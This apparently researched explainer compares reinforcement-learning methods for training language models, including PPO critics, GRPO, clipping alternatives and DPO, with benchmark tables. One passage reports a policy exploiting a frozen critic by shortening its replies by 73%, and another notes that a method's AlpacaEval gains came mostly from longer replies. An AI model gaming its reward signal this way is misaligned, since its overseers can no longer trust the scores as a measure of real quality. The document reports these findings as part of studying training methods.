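Wei and colleagues also varied how heavily PPO relied on the critic by setting $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha T)$ for a reply of $T$ tokens. At the first token of a long reply, the actual reward then has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, which is almost zero for $\alpha = 0.1$, 14% for 0.5 and 51% for 1.5. For a 4,096-token reply, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives a $\lambda$ of 0.9995, much closer to 1 than the 0.95 that OpenAI used for short summaries.

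The table gives average test scores for a 3-billion-parameter model on maths and a 4-billion-parameter agent on tasks in a Linux terminal:

| Task | Replies per batch | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Maths | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Maths | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Maths | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
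| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | Not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | Not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | Not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO outperformed GRPO with small batches, but GRPO caught up as the batches grew. With batches of 1,024 replies, PPO with $\alpha = 0.1$ fell behind GRPO, as the analysis predicts for a method whose bias does not shrink with batch size. PPO with less bootstrapping stayed level with GRPO.

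GRPO needed larger batches to overtake heavily bootstrapped PPO when episodes were longer. On a simulated pendulum, it overtook PPO at a batch size of 4 with 5-step episodes, 256 with 25-step episodes, and 65,536 with 200-step episodes. At the largest batch sizes, GRPO led or tied in 15 of 18 comparisons on control tasks. The three exceptions were all on HalfCheetah, a task with a simulated running robot.

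The critic saved computing time when the budget was small. On terminal tasks, PPO with batches of 128 roughly matched GRPO with batches of 512, and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. Pretraining the critic took about another 50, bringing PPO's total to about 141, still less than half of GRPO's. But with batches of 2,048, GRPO matched both versions of PPO and used 18% to 29% less computing time.

The terminal results come from a single training run for each combination of method and batch size. Their error margins come from repeated tests of the same finished model, so they don't measure how much a second training run would differ. The critics also received information hidden from the policy, such as the tests that graded each task. All the language-model rewards came from checkable answers, so the crossover could occur at a different point with a reward model trained on human comparisons.

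### Better critics

One way to improve the critic is to give it extra information, such as the reference answer, or the other replies to the same prompt and their rewards. Venkatraman and colleagues call this a *privileged* critic. The extra information does not bias the policy gradient at $\lambda = 1$ as long as it does not depend on the token the policy is about to choose. The critic can therefore see a reference answer, but not the rest of the policy's own reply, which depends on that token.

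In tests with a 4-billion-parameter model, privileged critics gave the best results on a mixture of reasoning puzzles, on predicting the behaviour of programs and on Sudoku. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where the critic saw the solved grid and so didn't have to work out whether a partial solution could still succeed. Wei and colleagues found much less benefit on maths. At the last token, a critic with the reference solution explained 97% of the variation in rewards, compared with 53% for an ordinary critic, but the finished policies differed by at most 0.9 percentage points in validation accuracy. Near the start of a reply, where much of the answer is still undecided, the two critics predicted about equally well.

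Venkatraman and colleagues also combine the critic with the leave-one-out average. Their method, TETHER, uses a weighted average of the two baselines, with the weight chosen so that the average best predicts the rewards. This gives a poor critic little influence while still letting a good one distinguish between tokens.

A different approach lets the critic reason before it predicts. An ordinary critic produces its estimate in a single pass through the network. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that making such critics larger, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, barely reduced their errors. The paper's *generative critic* writes out an assessment of the unfinished answer and then gives a score from 0 to 10. It picked the best of eight possible continuations 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for guessing.

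Estimating a policy's chance of success requires information about that policy as well as knowledge of the subject. The trained 8-billion-parameter critic had a mean squared error of 0.051, compared with 0.129 for GPT-5 when prompted to make the same estimate.

| Method | Average accuracy on six maths tests |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out REINFORCE | 49.9% |
| GRPO | 50.2% |
| PPO with an ordinary pretrained critic | 50.4% |
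| PPO with a generative critic | 51.9% |

The improvement of 1.5 points over ordinary PPO comes mostly from two small tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and takes about 2.1 times as much computation per training round. The result shows that a better critic can improve the policy. It does not show that this is the best use of the computation, because Shan and colleagues did not give the other methods the same computing budget.

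In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) went further and used the critic's estimates as the reward. A critic trained on answers marked right or wrong learns to predict the probability that an answer is right, so its estimate at the last token can replace checking the answer. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths with PPO, froze the critic and continued training the policy using only the critic's estimates as the reward. Average accuracy on four tests was 41.1%, compared with 41.8% when training continued with checked answers.

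Both runs started at 40.0%, so there was little room for a difference to appear. The critic had also already learned from about 560,000 checked answers, so the method mostly postpones the need for labels rather than removing it. The practical benefit is that a critic can judge an unfinished reply. When replies were cut off at 4,096 tokens, about half had no final answer, but training with the critic worked as well as training with checked answers and took 264 GPU-hours instead of 327.

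A policy can exploit the errors of a frozen critic, just as it can with any frozen reward model. This critic gave longer answers lower scores even when they were equally correct, and a policy trained on its raw scores shortened its replies by 73% within 100 steps. Li and colleagues corrected the scores for length and converted them to pass or fail, so the policy gained nothing by raising a score that already passed.

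### Alternatives to the clip

Li and colleagues also traced their earlier failures with critics to the size and noise of the policy updates. Training became stable when they took one gradient step on each whole batch, a setting in which clipping has no effect. Clipping can affect training when there are several steps per batch, or when the policy that generated the text differs from the one being trained.

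PPO clips each token separately, although the reward usually belongs to the whole reply. *Group sequence policy optimisation* (GSPO), which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in 2025, uses one ratio for the reply:

$$\rho(y) = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/T}$$

The reply's ratio is the geometric mean of its token ratios. If the ratios for "Sure" and "thing" are 1.3 and 1.25, the reply's ratio is 1.27, and the method clips both tokens or neither. In a 500-token reply, a single token with a ratio of 3 moves the mean only from 1 to 1.002, so the limits have to be far tighter than PPO's 0.8 and 1.2. The Qwen team reported stable training of mixture-of-experts models without needing to record and reuse expert choices, as T1's developers did.

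CISPO, from the Chinese company MiniMax's 2025 report on its M1 model, still works token by token but clips only the weight on the update. Ignoring the refinements, each token contributes

$$\text{clip}(\rho_t)\, \hat{A}_t\, \nabla \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where the program treats the clipped ratio as a constant. Suppose "Sure" has a ratio of 1.3 and an advantage of +0.5. PPO's clip removes its gradient entirely, while CISPO with the same limit keeps it with a weight of $1.2 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. This matters for rare words that change the course of an argument, such as "However". Their probability can double from 0.001 to 0.002 in one update, which puts them outside PPO's limits at once. MiniMax reported that CISPO matched a strong GRPO variant in half as many training steps. However, CISPO continues to push probabilities in the same direction after they pass the limit, so it restrains the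 policy less than PPO's clip does.

*Masking* discards tokens with extreme ratios. Wei and colleagues kept tokens with ratios between 0.5 and 5 and gave all others zero weight, regardless of the advantage's sign. Their ratio compares a token's probability under the policy in training with its probability in the software that generated the text, so it also reflects numerical differences between the two programs. They used masking for both PPO and GRPO, so their experiments do not show whether masking works better than clipping.

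*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) replaced the clip with Xie and colleagues' quadratic penalty. On maths, accuracy was similar to GRPO's in most tests. When each batch was reused for eight passes, GRPO became unstable for most models, but training with the penalty stayed stable. At 16 passes, training with the penalty also broke down for two of the three model sizes.

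They also tested the penalty in RLHF, with a learned reward model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Both reinforcement learning runs used leave-one-out advantages:

| Test | Supervised model | With the clip | With the quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 3.5% | 18.2% | 17.1% |
| AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for length | 5.2% | 7.3% | 11.3% |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 59.6% | 47.0% | 55.6% |
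| Average of six general tests | 60.3% | 53.1% | 57.7% |

The two methods look equally good before the length correction, but the clipped version then loses most of its improvement, because much of it came from writing longer replies. The penalty also preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. Part of this benefit may come from slower learning, since the penalty already halves the gradient at a ratio of 1.1 when $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Çağatan and colleagues kept the default settings of a program that uses the clip, and a lower learning rate might have helped the clipped version too.

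Whether to keep the KL penalty towards the reference model is a separate choice. Wei and colleagues and Li and colleagues left it out when training on checkable answers. With a learned reward model, removing the KL penalty lowered the clipped version's average on the general tests from 53.1% to 50.5%, but hardly affected the version with the quadratic penalty.

### Direct preference optimisation

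*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes reinforcement learning itself. It starts from the best policy under a KL penalty, which is the reference model reweighted by $e^{R/\beta}$. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$R(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it is the same for every reply to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Substituting this difference into the loss for training a reward model gives a loss for training the policy:

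$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the reply a person chose, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training needs only the policy and the frozen reference model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the policy does not have to generate anything during training, which makes DPO much easier to implement than PPO.

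In the two-token example, people prefer "Sure thing" to "No way" about 65% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.6. With $\beta = 0.5$, DPO's loss is lowest when "Sure thing" is 2.2 times as likely as "No way". The best policy calculated earlier has the same ratio, 0.64 to 0.29.

Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that a DPO model can also be read as a Q-function. Under the best policy, $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for a single token equals $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V$ is the soft value. With $\beta = 0.5$, the two tokens of "Sure thing" get 0.17 and 0.21, and those of "Sure way" get 0.17 and −0.79. The values for each reply add up to its reward minus 0.62, the soft value of the starting state.

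Although DPO trains on whole replies, its token probabilities can indicate which token was the mistake. Unlike DQN, it learns these values without bootstrapping. But this interpretation is exact only for the optimal policy. A few comparisons of "Sure thing" with "No way" constrain only the probabilities of the whole replies, so many different token probabilities would fit them.

The loss also does not depend on the probabilities of replies that nobody compared. If "Sure thing" fell from 0.30 to 0.20 and "No way" fell from 0.45 to 0.09, their ratio would be right and the loss would be at its minimum. The remaining 71% of the probability would go to "Sure way" and "No thing", the two worst replies.

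*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. With exact optimisation, the policies that minimise DPO's loss include every policy that PPO can reach from a learned reward model, plus some that PPO cannot reach. In the paper's example, DPO gives 90% of the probability to a reply that has zero probability under the reference model. A real language model gives almost every reply some probability, so PPO could make such a shift, but it would incur a large KL penalty.

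### How DPO compares with PPO

Xu and colleagues then compared the methods on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. In iterative DPO, the current model writes new replies, and a reward model or a set of tests labels them for the next round.

| Task and measure | Supervised | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, safe replies | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Dialogue, helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
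| Introductory programming problems | 38.6% | Not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Programming contests | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety, but its replies were less helpful. On a second dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred PPO's replies 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and rated the rest as ties. The gap was much wider in programming, where the reward came from running tests rather than from human preferences.

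PPO needed careful tuning to achieve this. With batches of 64 and no normalisation of advantages, it solved 18.0% of the introductory problems, far fewer than the supervised model, so testing only this version would have made PPO look harmful. Normalising the advantages raised the figure to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy to 44.4%.

Later work suggests the difference is smaller for human preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites experiments by Ivison and colleagues in which better preference data improved results by 8%, while using PPO instead of DPO improved them by 2.5%. It recommends PPO when the budget allows four to eight times the training cost and either the comparisons cover too few kinds of reply or the model needs to explore beyond them. By default, it recommends SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference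 model and divides each reply's log-probability by its length.

Much of PPO's remaining advantage seems to come from training on fresh replies. *Humanline* (2025) cites studies in which DPO on samples from the latest policy closed much of the gap with PPO. It also cites a version of PPO trained on a fixed dataset that performed about as well as ordinary DPO. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that collecting new comparisons between rounds made DPO much stronger. The new replies do not always have to come from the latest policy, so training can generate them in large batches.

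Learning a separate reward model may also help. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) construct a case with a sparse true reward in which learning a reward model first takes far fewer comparisons than DPO. They also prove that no method is always best. If neither the reward model nor the policy can represent the right answer exactly, the better choice depends on which of them is further off, and DPO on fresh samples can outperform both standard DPO and learning a reward model first.

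### What developers use

Most recipes published in 2025 for training on checkable answers dropped the critic. Li and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and MiniMax-M1 as examples. Some later methods still use a critic. The 2026 report on T1 describes training its terminal agent using PPO with a pretrained critic, and Wei and colleagues describe SAO, a critic-based method from July 2026 that trains agents on maths and coding with batches of 128. Both fit the finding that critics help most when attempts are long and resource-intensive.

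Published practice is more mixed for training on human preferences, where no single algorithm has replaced PPO. DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1 on tasks without checkable answers as well as on maths. Other developers use DPO or related methods, sometimes before reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not usually disclose which algorithm they use to train their current flagship models, although Xu and colleagues named PPO as the method behind the early versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Published recipes therefore describe mainly open-weight models and academic experiments, and may not represent the largest training runs.
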